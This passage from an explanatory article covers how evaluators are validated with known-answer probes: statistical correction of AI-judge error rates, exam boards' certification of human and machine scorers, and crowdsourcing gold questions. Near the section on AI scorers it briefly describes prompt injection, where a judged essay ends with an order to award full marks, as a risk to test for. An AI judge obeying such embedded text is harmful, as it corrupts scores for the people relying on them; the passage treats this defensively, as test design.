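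Experts who supply the known verdicts could instead grade a random sample of real answers, and nobody would need the evaluator. In the example, 200 such grades would estimate the 50% share to within 7 percentage points, compared with 9 for the corrected score. Lee and colleagues show that, for an evaluator equally accurate on good and bad answers, the corrected score can be more precise than direct grading only if this accuracy is above about 85%. At 90%, it is more precise only when between 17% and 83% of the answers are bad. None of the seven AI judges they compared with human preferences between chatbots was accurate enough, though one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The correction is more attractive when the known verdicts are easy to obtain, as they are with planted errors.

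### Certifying that failures are below a limit

Sometimes a developer needs to show only that a model's failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Noisy but Valid* by running the correction in reverse. They calculate what share of answers the evaluator would fail if the model were exactly at the limit, then subtract a margin so that such a model has only about a 5% chance of passing. The margin is 1.645 standard errors, which account for the uncertainty in D, A and the evaluator's total.

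If the limit is 10%, the same evaluator would fail 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 16%, of the answers from a model at the limit. The table shows the threshold, after subtracting the margin, for an evaluation of 10,000 answers.

| Probes of each kind | The model passes if the evaluator fails fewer than | True failure rate with an even chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.6% | none |
| 500 | 13.9% | 6.5% |
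| D and A known exactly | 15.4% | 9.0% |

The evaluator fails 10% of good answers, so we would expect even a flawless model to miss the 9.6% threshold. Judging more answers would not help, because nearly all of the margin comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. Feng and colleagues call the difference between a test with estimated error rates and one with exactly known rates the "oracle gap". More probes reduce this gap, as does reliable prior knowledge that limits the range of D and A.

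An expert could certify the flawless model by grading 29 randomly chosen answers and finding no failures. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the evaluator gives a good model a better chance of passing than the expert labels alone. The evaluator helps when it detects most failures and raises few false alarms, and their experiments with toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies broadly agree with this. The 5% risk of certifying a bad model is approximate, and is less accurate when there are very few labelled items or failures are very rare.

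### Using a random sample of real answers

Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to combine many automated verdicts with a few expert ones. Experts grade a random sample of the real answers. The tester subtracts the evaluator's fail rate on that sample from the experts' fail rate, then adds the result to the evaluator's fail rate on all the answers.

Suppose the evaluator fails 40% of all answers. In a sample of 200, the experts fail 96 answers (48%) and the evaluator fails 76 (38%). The evaluator's rate is 10 points too low on the sample, so we add 10 points to 40% and estimate that 50% of all answers are bad. The experts' grades alone would have given 48%, but the sample seems to contain a slightly smaller share of bad answers than the full set, since the evaluator failed a smaller share of it.

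Several methods fit one formula:

estimate = s + λ × (r − t)

where s is the experts' fail share on the sample, t is the evaluator's fail share on the sample, and λ sets how much weight the evaluator gets. The margins of error below are for 95% intervals when half of the answers are bad, D is 0.7, A is 0.1 and the evaluator judges a very large number of answers.

| Method | λ | Estimate | Margin of error |
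|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grades alone | 0 | 48% | 6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 50% | 6.0 points |
| Tuned version | 0.63 | 49% | 5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.7 | 51% | 8.9 points |

For Rogan–Gladen, λ is 1/(D − A), which scales up the two-point gap between r and t to allow for the evaluator's errors. This treats the gap as a real difference in the share of bad answers, but in a random sample much of it is due to chance. The tuned version uses the λ that gives the smallest margin.

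Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the evaluator is perfect. They also derive the most precise estimator, which replaces each verdict with the share of bad answers among the labelled answers that got the same verdict. For pass/fail verdicts, tuned prediction-powered inference is equally precise. For ratings from 1 to 5, the new estimator can be more precise because it does not assume that each extra point means the same improvement in quality. They tested the methods on three pairs of chatbots for which people had voted on the better answer, using 41 to 49 of the votes as labels for each pair. The 90% intervals for one chatbot's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the best methods, 35 to 44 with untuned prediction-powered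 inference, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

These gains depend on the labelled answers being a random sample of the real ones, which planted probes are not. The refund judge has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If half the probes are bad, it fails 50% of them, which matches the true share, so prediction-powered inference makes no adjustment. If 5% of the real answers are bad, the judge fails 14% of all real answers, and prediction-powered inference leaves the estimate at 14%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80, which is the correct 5%.

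### When the error rates differ

Lee and colleagues allow the share of bad items to differ between the probes and the real answers, but they allow no other shift, so D and A must be the same in both. In a simulation, they kept half of the real answers bad and varied the share of bad items in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased.

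Medical experience suggests that the share of bad items and the error rates often change together. Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in 1978 that a test's sensitivity and specificity can differ between groups of patients, for instance with the severity of the disease, according to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*. When a test developed where a disease is common is used where the disease is rare, it typically detects a smaller share of cases and raises fewer false alarms, according to Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. An improving chatbot may change in a similar way if its obvious mistakes disappear first and the subtle ones remain.

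Planted errors can be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and the size of the resulting mistake is simple to calculate. If only the detection rate is off, the correction multiplies the true share by

(real D − A) / (measured D − A)

Suppose half of the real answers are bad, and the evaluator catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. If it catches 90% of the planted errors because they are more blatant, the corrected estimate of the share of bad answers is 37.5% instead of 50%. If the planted errors are unusually subtle and it catches only half of them, the estimate is 75%. Mohammadi's judge flagged 6 natural early stops. Correcting that count by its detection rate on planted ones would give about 7 faulty runs instead of 13.

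Known-good probes can mislead in the same way. Suppose 5% of the real answers are bad and the evaluator detects 70% of bad answers. It wrongly fails 10% of the good real answers but only 5% of the known-good probes, which are short and clearly written. The evaluator then fails 13% of the real answers, and correcting with the 5% rate from the probes gives an estimate that 12% are bad, more than twice the true share.

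A tester may not notice that planted errors have the wrong difficulty. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two language models the same instructions for planting four types of error in answers to the same 200 questions. An automated check rated the two sets of errors about equally subtle. Yet when seven AI judges chose between the correct and flawed answers, their scores were 17.8 points lower on average with the second model's errors, and up to 40 points lower for invented facts. The ranking of the judges stayed much the same for three of the four types, so such probes may help a developer choose between evaluators even when the error rates they measure are wrong.

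The same study used each judge's error rates on the whole benchmark to correct that judge's accuracy, both overall and on each type of error. Of the 35 corrected figures, 30 were above 100%, and one reached 174%. Li, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the items for the separate error types being easier than the benchmark as a whole. A tester who sees an accuracy above 100% may suspect a problem, but would have no such reason to question the 37.5% in the earlier example, because it looks plausible.

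Corrected comparisons between two models are especially error-prone, because dividing by D − A magnifies any difference in how the evaluator treats them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the language models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but an AI judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a D − A of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

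Fiedler therefore recommends measuring D − A separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. This check catches the failure on biology questions but misses one on mathematics questions, where the two values did not differ detectably and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Error rates measured on one version of a system may also not hold for the next. In Li's study of coding agents, the judges' raw verdicts misstated the difference between an old version and a new one by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old one increased the average error to 19.5 points. Collecting fresh labels for both versions avoids this problem, but with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval by only 5%.

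Studies that use the correction do not always test this assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to an AI classifier that decides whether comments from two reviewers of a scientific paper are similar. The classifier recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study also corrects the totals for pairs of comments from two human reviewers, although none of the tested pairs were of that kind. It calls the assumption that the error rates carry over "plausible but untested".

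If the error rates vary with something the tester can observe, such as the length of an answer, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring them separately for short and long answers, correcting each group and combining the results. This doesn't work if the rates vary with how hard an error is to spot, because nobody can sort the real answers by difficulty without first finding the errors. A tester can check directly whether the evaluator's error rates on the probes match its rates on real answers by having experts grade a random sample of the real answers. But a tester with such a sample can use it for tuned prediction-powered inference, which is more precise than the correction and doesn't need the rates to match.

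## How examination boards certify human and machine scorers

A large writing test needs many raters, and an essay's grade should not depend on which rater reads it. Examination boards therefore test their raters on responses with known scores, both before they start grading and while they work. Many boards also use scoring programs, which they approve by comparing the programs' scores with human ones.

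### Certifying human raters

The known scores come from experts. ETS, which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, recommends in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) that several experts agree on a "consensus score" for each sample response. These samples serve as the probes, so they should cover every score level and include odd cases, such as off-topic answers.

Trainees study the scoring rules alongside examples of each score level, then practise on pre-scored responses and find out which scores they got wrong. They then take a certification test. In an example from the 2005 ETS guidelines by Baldwin, Fowles and Livingston, trainees score 50 essays on a scale from 1 to 6. They must give exactly the right score to at least 25 and may be more than one point off on no more than two.

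Boards commonly allow trainees who fail the certification test to take it again, and may dismiss or retrain those who fail twice. On the state tests run by the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education, scorers get two attempts to qualify for each question, and those who fail both cannot score that question. Raters who pass usually take a shorter calibration test before every shift. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) describes calibration as a way to control rater drift, meaning changes over time in how raters apply the criteria.

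Results on these tests predict later accuracy. Ricker-Pedley (2011) had 45 raters score a calibration set of 75 responses and then 100 more from a retired GRE question. Raters who did better on the first set were also more accurate on the second, and longer calibration tests were better predictors. In another experiment, 48 people with little or no grading experience scored 20 essays, earning three points for an exact score and one for a score that was one off. Eighteen reached the pass mark of 38 points, and 14 of them went on to score 100 other essays. For those 14, test points correlated at 0.73 with later accuracy, although with so few raters the 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 0.91.

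The pass mark in that experiment was only slightly higher than the score a rater could expect without reading any essays. Experienced raters gave 42% of the essays a 4 and another 47% a 3 or a 5. If the 20 test essays had the same mix, a rater who gave every essay a 4 would have earned about 35 points, which was also the median for the 48 recruits. If the test had equal numbers of essays at all six levels, that rater would earn about 17 points. ETS recommends that the test essays cover all the score levels where possible, for much the same reason that a tester of AI judges needs enough known-bad probes.

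### Checks during live scoring

Once scoring begins, boards mix more pre-scored responses, called validity responses, into each rater's work without labelling them. ETS describes two unnamed testing programmes. One had a stable pool of experienced raters and made about every 20th response a validity response. The other needed raters only once a year and made every 10th response a validity response. It also assigned one scoring leader to every 6 raters, while the first programme had one for every 12.

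When one response in 20 is a validity response, a rater who scores 100 responses sees only five. That is too few to conclude much from, so boards combine results over longer periods. Leaders also rescore some of each rater's work, which catches problems sooner, but a leader's score is a weaker standard than a consensus score because it is one person's judgement.

A rater whose accuracy falls below the required level has to retrain and do better on a later check, or leave the pool. The board must also decide whether to recheck a sample of the scores the rater has already given, or discard all of those scores and have other raters score the responses again. Either way, it needs a record of who scored what and when. A developer who finds a fault in an AI judge needs a similar record of which version of the judge gave each verdict.

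Boards also test whether the whole pool of raters has drifted. Each year, the first programme took 2,000 responses from the previous three years and mixed them with new ones, without telling the raters which were old. Staff investigated if the average new score for the old responses at any level differed from the original score by more than a quarter of a point.

Some consensus scores in the key turn out to be doubtful once raters use them, and test takers find new ways of answering. ETS therefore advises boards to re-examine the sample responses regularly and remove those that no longer fit.

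### Admitting a scoring program

Boards usually compare a program's scores with human ones by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the two sets of scores) / (average squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, a human and two programs score the same ten essays.

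| Scorer | Scores | Exact agreement with the human | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | | |
| Program A | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 80% | 0.88 |
| Program B | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 1 | 90% | 0.57 |

Program A is one point off on two essays, so the average squared difference is 0.2. Pairing every human score with every score from A would give an average squared difference of 1.7, and 1 − 0.2/1.7 is 0.88. Program B makes only one error, but it is three points off, which adds 9 to the sum of squared differences.

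Another common measure, the standardized mean difference, is the gap between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. It shows whether a program is more lenient or harsher overall than the human raters. It is zero for A and about −0.3 for B.

The usual thresholds come from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012). As ETS restates them, the QWK between program and human should be at least 0.70 and less than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans. If two human raters reach a QWK of 0.85 with each other, a program needs more than 0.75. The standardized mean difference should be smaller than 0.10 or 0.15. Boards also set such limits for people. The second programme investigated human raters whose QWK fell below 0.80 on validity responses or below 0.75 with each other.

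### Allowing for errors in the human scores

ETS warns against using these thresholds to accept or reject a scoring program automatically. QWK tends to be lower on scales with few score levels, while exact agreement tends to be higher, so the same value can indicate a good program on one test and a poor one on another. The right threshold also depends on what is at stake for the test taker.

QWK also counts human errors against the program. Suppose half the variance in the human scores is rater error, so two raters' scores correlate at only 0.5. A perfect program would give each response its true score, the average that a very large number of raters would give. But its QWK with a single rater would be only 0.67, below the 0.70 threshold. The same can happen to an AI judge if a single annotator supplies the key.

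ETS researchers have proposed an alternative, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, define it as

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared difference between the program's scores and the true scores) / (variance of the true scores)

A program that gave every response the average score would have a PRMSE of 0, and a perfect program would have 1. Nobody can observe the true scores, but two ratings of the same response show how much human raters err. Suppose the true scores have a variance of 0.8 and rater errors add 0.2. If the program's average squared difference from single human ratings is 0.28, then 0.2 of that comes from the raters and 0.08 from the program, so the PRMSE is 1 − 0.08/0.8, or 0.90.

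Only some responses need a second rating. In the data that Casabianca and colleagues used, 568 of 11,532 test takers had two ratings. On one question, the two human ratings correlated at 0.82, so even a perfect program could not have correlated above 0.91 with a single rating. The scoring program's proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) on that question was 0.986.

Casabianca and colleagues also mention a question where QWK was 0.86 and the standardized mean difference was 0.01, both comfortably acceptable, but PRMSE was only 0.25. By the formulas above, a QWK of 0.86 with nearly equal averages implies a PRMSE above 0.4 on the same scores. The figures probably come from different samples or from scores that were rounded differently, so this case is weak evidence that a bad scoring program can have a high QWK.

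ETS treats a PRMSE above 0.95 as a sign that a program is largely interchangeable with human raters, and one below 0.70 as very limited evidence that the program measures the intended skills. Between those values, the threshold should depend on how central human judgement is to what the question measures, how the score enters the final result, and how much harm a wrong score could do. ETS also advises everyone with an interest in the result to agree on the threshold before the evaluation, so that nobody chooses one the program has already passed.

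### The Texas record

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* shows how these thresholds work at scale. It covers 9.69 million answers to 24 questions, 8 of them essay questions, on state reading and writing tests. A scoring engine graded every answer, and human scores replaced the engine's on about 28% of them, leaving nearly 7 million answers with only the engine's score.

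Human raters received three groups of answers. About 10% of all answers were a random sample used to check the engine. Another 2% had unusual features, such as many unfamiliar words. A further 16% were answers for which a statistical model predicted that the engine's score was less likely to match a human's. Soon after the test closed, the engine's developer retrained it on part of the random sample and used the new version to rescore all the answers.

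For short answers, the engine's exact agreement with the human score could be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two humans. The limit was 0.10 for QWK and 0.15 for the standardized mean difference. Essay scores combined two ratings, so there was no comparable figure for agreement between humans, but the engine needed a QWK of at least 0.70. On the random sample, all 24 questions met the criteria, and QWK for the essays ranged from 0.81 to 0.92. The table gives the averages for short answers.

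| Short answers | Exact agreement, two humans | Exact agreement, engine and human | QWK, two humans | QWK, engine and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Low-confidence answers | 78.9% | 72.5% | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The statistical model found answers that the engine scored badly. Human raters found them harder too, but the engine's agreement fell much further. Together, the two rows suggest that the engine's score matched the human one on roughly 90% of the short answers it scored alone. An AI judge could work the same way, with people grading both a random sample and the items the judge is most likely to get wrong. The random sample is still necessary because only it can reveal errors the statistical model did not predict.

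The comparison between engine and human raters somewhat favors the engine. The engine was compared with scores in which experts had settled some of the disagreements, while the figure for two humans compares single readings. The random sample also included answers used in the retraining. On 1,919 answers held back from retraining, one tenth-grade question failed the test for exact agreement, which was 77.0% for the engine and 84.1% for two humans. On the full random sample, the gap was 4.6 points instead of 7.1, and the question passed.

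Fixed rules gave zero to about 10% of the essays, mostly ones that had eight words or fewer or consisted largely of copied text. These essays never went to human raters, so the random sample could not show whether any of the zeros were wrong. A team using an AI judge has the same problem if a filter rejects some outputs before they reach the judge and the team samples only the rest.

### Choosing probes by difficulty

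Examination boards also have a theory for deciding which questions tell them most about a test taker. Item response theory places the difficulty of questions and the ability of test takers on one scale. A tester can treat probes as the questions and evaluators as the test takers. In the two-parameter model, which the English test studied by Casabianca and colleagues uses for right-or-wrong questions, the probability of a correct answer is

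P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

where t is the evaluator's ability, b is the probe's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the probe separates stronger evaluators from weaker ones. Each verdict provides an amount of information about t equal to

a²P(1 − P)

The standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total information. A probe is most informative when P is one half, because the verdict is then hardest to predict. The table shows the result for a = 1.

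| Ability minus difficulty (t − b) | Chance of a correct verdict | Information | Probes needed to match 50 at t − b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 64 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 119 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 277 |

A very easy probe, with t − b = 3, provides 18% as much information as one that matches the evaluator's ability. A tester who wants to rank several good evaluators should therefore use few probes with blatant errors. A tester who only needs to know whether an evaluator clears a pass mark should choose probes that an evaluator at the pass mark would find difficult, regardless of the ability of the evaluator being tested.

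This model doesn't account for the chance that an evaluator giving pass/fail verdicts is right by luck. If a guess has an even chance of being correct, the usual extension of the model makes a probe most informative when the evaluator gets it right about 81% of the time.

Probes chosen by difficulty are not a representative sample, so they cannot show what share of real errors an evaluator would catch. Estimating a and b also requires verdicts from many evaluators on the same probes, and a developer may have only ten AI judges, several of them built on the same model, while a board has thousands of test takers. The theory also assumes that a probe that is harder for one evaluator is harder for the others, and AI judges may break this assumption. For example, Mohammadi's larger judge caught the voucher promises but almost no others. If other judges found the voucher wording harder, a single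 scale of difficulty would not predict that result.

### When the scorer is an AI model

A machine scorer that meets the same threshold as a human rater can still do more harm. ETS notes that human errors are typically unrelated to other characteristics of the test taker, but a machine's errors may not be. Suppose a student writes six essays, each scored by a different rater. If the raters' errors are independent with a standard deviation of half a point, the error in the student's average score has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. If one program instead scores all six and overrates the student's style by half a point each time, the average is half a point too high, and writing more essays would not reduce the error.

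Boards check whether a scoring program scores any group of test takers differently than human raters do. In Texas, the program met all its criteria for most groups, including Black, Latino and White students. It fell short on one two-point question for boys and on one for students still learning English. Such checks can find unfairness only between groups the board thought to compare.

Wang and von Davier (2014), in *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters*, argue for consistently monitoring both human and automated scoring over time. Older scoring programs calculate features such as grammar and text complexity and combine them in a statistical model, so a board can examine which features affect the score. Generative AI appeals to boards partly because it saves the work of designing those features, but it is harder to inspect.

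In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) ask for more evidence when the scorer is generative AI. The board has to justify its choice of model and its prompts, and show that the scores are repeatable, stable over time and fair. It can test repeatability by submitting the same responses several times and counting how often the scores change, and check stability by rescoring old responses after every model update.

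The experiments on whether certification predicts later accuracy tested people. They support testing scorers before and during their work, but they cannot show that a pass mark designed for people is adequate for a language model. A model may match the consensus score on 50 ordinary essays and still fail on a kind of response that would never confuse a human rater. Casabianca and colleagues include prompt injection, where the model treats text in a response as an instruction, among the risks to examine. A certification test for an AI judge should therefore contain several essays that end with an order to award full marks, even though a test for people does not need them.

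## How crowdsourcing platforms use questions with known answers

On crowdsourcing platforms, companies and researchers pay many people small sums for short tasks such as labelling images. Unlike examination boards, which choose and train their raters, these buyers, called requesters, rely on workers who are mostly strangers and may leave after a few minutes. Requesters therefore test workers with gold questions, the platforms' version of known-answer probes. Workers answer some of these in an entry quiz, and the platform mixes others into the paid work without identifying them. Many platforms also show workers the correct answer after a mistake, so gold questions can train workers as well as test them.

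### The 70% rule

For *A Multi-Axis Annotation Scheme for Event Temporal Relations*, Ning, Wu and Roth (2018) had workers on the platform CrowdFlower read news stories and judge which of two events came first. To qualify, a worker had to get at least 7 of 10 gold questions right, drawn at random from a set that experts had answered. More gold questions then appeared without notice, and workers had to keep their accuracy on these at 70% or higher until the end. The team removed workers who fell below 70% and discarded all their answers, including those from before the drop. At least five workers judged each item, and the team used the majority answer.

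The 70% threshold was CrowdFlower's default, according to *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), which also used workers' scores on the gold questions to weight their votes when there was a tie. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) used Amazon Mechanical Turk and stopped workers who scored below about 70%, paid them for what they had done and threw out their responses. Appen, a data company that agreed to buy CrowdFlower's successor in 2019, lets requesters choose the threshold but disregards every answer from a worker who falls below it, according to its *Guide To: Test Question Settings*. Throwing out everything wastes some good work, but a low score on gold questions does not show which of the worker's other answers are wrong.

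A ten-question quiz is a weak entry test. The table shows how often workers of different ability would reach 70% on the quiz, and how often they would reach it on 30 later gold questions if the platform checked the score once at the end.

| True accuracy | At least 7 of 10 | At least 21 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 60% | 38% | 18% |
| 70% | 65% | 59% |
| 80% | 88% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99% |

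One in six people who guess at yes/no questions would pass the quiz, so most of the protection comes from the later questions. Checking the score after every question catches guessers sooner, but it also removes more good workers who have a run of bad luck. The quiz scores of those who pass are also misleading. Among guessers, only the lucky ones pass, so their average score is 74%.

When most workers fail, the question itself may be the problem. Ning and colleagues first asked workers to compare the start times of events and also their end times. For start times, 50% of workers passed the quiz, and those who passed answered 67% of the gold questions correctly. For end times, only 11% passed, and they answered 37% correctly. The team concluded that end times were much harder to judge, partly because news stories often leave durations vague, and removed them from the task. In the final version,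 workers agreed with the experts on 88% of the gold questions.

Platforms also watch for faulty gold questions. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* explains that the system automatically pauses a job if too many workers miss a gold question and contest the answer. According to Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*, correcting a wrong answer in the key also updates the scores of everyone who attempted the question, and workers who failed because of the error can return. A developer could likewise recalculate AI judges' results whenever someone corrects the key.

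### Turning common mistakes into gold questions

Experts can write only so many gold questions by hand, and the questions they write may not include the mistakes that workers actually make. Oleson and colleagues, in *Programmatic Gold* (2011), proposed generating the questions from observed errors instead. Suppose workers check whether a web address belongs to a particular shop. The requester would proceed as follows:

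1. Run a small batch of the task and look for common mistakes. Perhaps many workers accept the website of another shop with a similar name.
2. Take records that are known to be correct and plant that mistake in them, by replacing each shop's web address with that of a similarly named one. The correct verdict on each altered record is now "wrong".
3. Mix the altered records into the paid work, along with some unaltered ones.
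4. When a worker accepts an altered record, explain the mistake, for example by pointing out that the address on the website is in a different town.

Once the requester has written a rule for making a particular mistake, a program can apply it to thousands of records. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, note that this allows a larger share of gold questions without raising costs. The requester must still check samples, because an altered record may still be correct, for example when two shops with similar names share an owner and a website. The method catches only workers who make the kinds of mistake found in the first batch, so the requester has to keep looking for new kinds of mistake.

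### The mix of correct answers

In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) tested whether gold questions work best when their answers have the same mix as the real items. They had 255 workers on Mechanical Turk label results from an online shop's search engine as "matching", "not matching", "off topic" or "spam". For example, a phone case returned for the search "iPhone" was "not matching". About 83% of the real results were "not matching".

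The experiment divided the workers among five versions of the task that differed only in the share of gold answers that were "not matching", which ranged from 8% to 84%. Each worker trained on 20 gold items and then saw 5 more for every 20 real ones, with an explanation after each mistake. The platform warned workers whose accuracy was too low and blocked them if it did not improve.

Individual workers were most accurate when the gold answers had about the same mix as the real ones. Their average accuracy rose steadily from 69%, when 8% of the gold answers were "not matching", to 79%, when 84% were. But a worker who answered "not matching" every time would have scored 83%. The requester also cares more about the final labels, which came from a majority vote among five workers. These labels were most accurate when the gold set had about as many "matching" answers as "not matching" ones.

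| | Balanced gold answers | Gold answers that mirrored the real mix |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gold answers that were "not matching" | 47% | 84% |
| Average accuracy of individual workers | 75% | 79% |
| Majority accuracy to expect if workers erred independently | about 90% | about 93% |
| Actual accuracy of the majority vote | 87.7% | 85.0% |
| Other results that the majority wrongly called "not matching" | about 30% | about 42% |

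The third row is a calculation for five equally accurate workers, and the last follows from the precision and recall that Le and colleagues report. Together they suggest that workers who saw mostly "not matching" in the gold questions learned to expect that answer and so tended to make the same mistakes, which a vote cannot correct when most of the voters share them.

The evidence for the balanced mix is fairly weak. The reported percentages fit a test set of 600 results, so the difference between the two votes would be only 16 results. Each mix was also tested with only one group of workers, in which between 17 and 37 passed the training. Appen still tells requesters to include equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers where they can.

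### Showing workers their mistakes

Hettiachchi and colleagues tested feedback on a harder task, drawing boxes around all the faces in a photograph. They used 140 photographs with 1 to 14 faces each. They scored each face by dividing the area shared by the worker's box and the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered, and a missed face scored zero. For example, if both boxes are 10 units square and the worker's is one unit too far to the right, they share 90 square units and cover 110, which gives a score of 82%.

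In the first experiment, "visible gold" raised the average score above the baseline, but changing the pay or splitting the work into smaller pieces did not. With visible gold, workers who finished a gold photograph saw the correct boxes next to their own, with a score for each face. The team then compared several schedules for showing gold photographs.

| Gold photographs | Average score |
|---|---|
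| None | 73.7% |
| Only at the start | 75.5% |
| One for every four ordinary photographs | 75.5% |
| Many at the start, then fewer | 75.7% |
| Many at the start, then fewer, with bonuses, blocking and a running score | 79.3% |

Hettiachchi and colleagues conclude that an entry test combined with regular testing works better than either alone. When workers saw gold photographs only at the start, their scores fell as they did more work, while both schedules with later tests kept quality steady. The combined schedule also needed only 11 gold photographs in every 100, compared with 20 for regular testing alone. The averages do not support the conclusion, since the combined schedule is ahead by only 0.2 points and each average has a standard error of about 0.6.

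The paper reports a gain of about 7% for its best version, a rise of 5.6 points from 73.7% to 79.3%. That version paid bonuses for good scores and showed workers their current average. Workers who did badly on a gold photograph got another one next, and the system could block anyone who failed three in a row. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing careless workers, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the feedback. The improvement was largest on photographs with many faces, where workers had been least accurate before.

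### Gold questions for preference labels

Chatbot developers pay people to choose the better of two responses, then use the choices to train their models. Many of these comparisons have no clearly correct answer, so it is hard to tell a careless annotator from one with unusual taste. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend gold questions that have nearly certain answers and the same format and distribution as the rest of the work. They suggest using a few tens to a hundred.

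To find such questions, they use a reward model, a program trained to predict which response people will prefer. If the model gives the first response a probability p of being preferred, its certainty is

2 × |½ − p|

which is 0 for an even split and 0.9 for a probability of 95%. The requester selects the pairs with the highest certainty, and experts can then remove any doubtful ones. On most of the six datasets they tested, the reward model agreed with the human choice for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about.

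Liu, Cai and colleagues also tested the idea with 90 annotators from the research platform Prolific. Each annotator compared nine pairs of responses for safety. Two of the pairs were gold questions, and annotators could earn a bonus by answering both correctly. Half the annotators saw gold questions that looked like ordinary ones. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which response to select, a common attention check in surveys.

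| Kind of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both gold questions right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction to select one response | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated the annotators by 11 points, and the attention checks separated them by 7. With 45 annotators in each half and only seven other pairs to judge, that difference could easily be due to chance. Two gold questions are also far fewer than the paper recommends. A requester who rejected everyone who missed one would have lost annotators who were right 81% of the time.

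The paper models annotators who make only the effort needed to earn the bonus. If an annotator's accuracy were fixed, adding gold questions would quickly make the test result almost certain. But a longer, more reliable test also lets an annotator work closer to the pass mark without much risk of losing the bonus. When the requester adjusts the contract to keep effort at the desired level, the remaining uncertainty shrinks only as 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4.

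The two selection criteria can conflict, because the pairs a reward model is most certain about are easier than average and so do not match the distribution of the real work. This matters little for catching people who are not paying attention, since they will miss easy questions too. It matters more for AI judges, which can process every word and still misjudge a subtle case. Pairs that are easy for one model are also often easy for others, so a reward model may select the probes that an AI judge is least likely to fail.

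### When workers recognise the gold questions

*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) shows that workers can learn to recognise gold questions when the set is small and reused. Their scores on these questions then no longer indicate how carefully they do the ordinary work. Requesters can reduce the risk by keeping a large pool, retiring questions after a limited number of uses and adding new ones throughout the job.

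A large pool is also necessary because Appen shows each gold question to a worker only once. Appen recommends 50 to 100 per job. If a worker answers 10 in the quiz and then one on every page of five items, a set of 50 runs out after 160 real items, and a set of 100 runs out after 360. The worker then has to stop unless the requester allows work to continue without tests. Requesters can also hide the answers to gold questions, which makes the questions harder to share but means workers no longer benefit from feedback.

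AI judges do not share answers, and a judge that starts afresh with each item retains nothing from earlier probes. But published probes can end up in the training data of later models, so a tester who wants to measure accuracy needs fresh probes for a new model as well as after revising the judge's instructions.

### What to borrow for AI judges

The method of Oleson and colleagues suits AI judges well. The developer of the refund judge could read a sample of its verdicts on real answers, find that it often overlooks wrong deadlines for sale items, and write a rule that inserts this error into a hundred correct answers. Researchers have since planted errors for AI judges in much the same way. A crowd worker would see an explanation after a mistake, but most AI judges do not learn from one item to the next, so the developer has to put the explanation in the judge's instructions instead.

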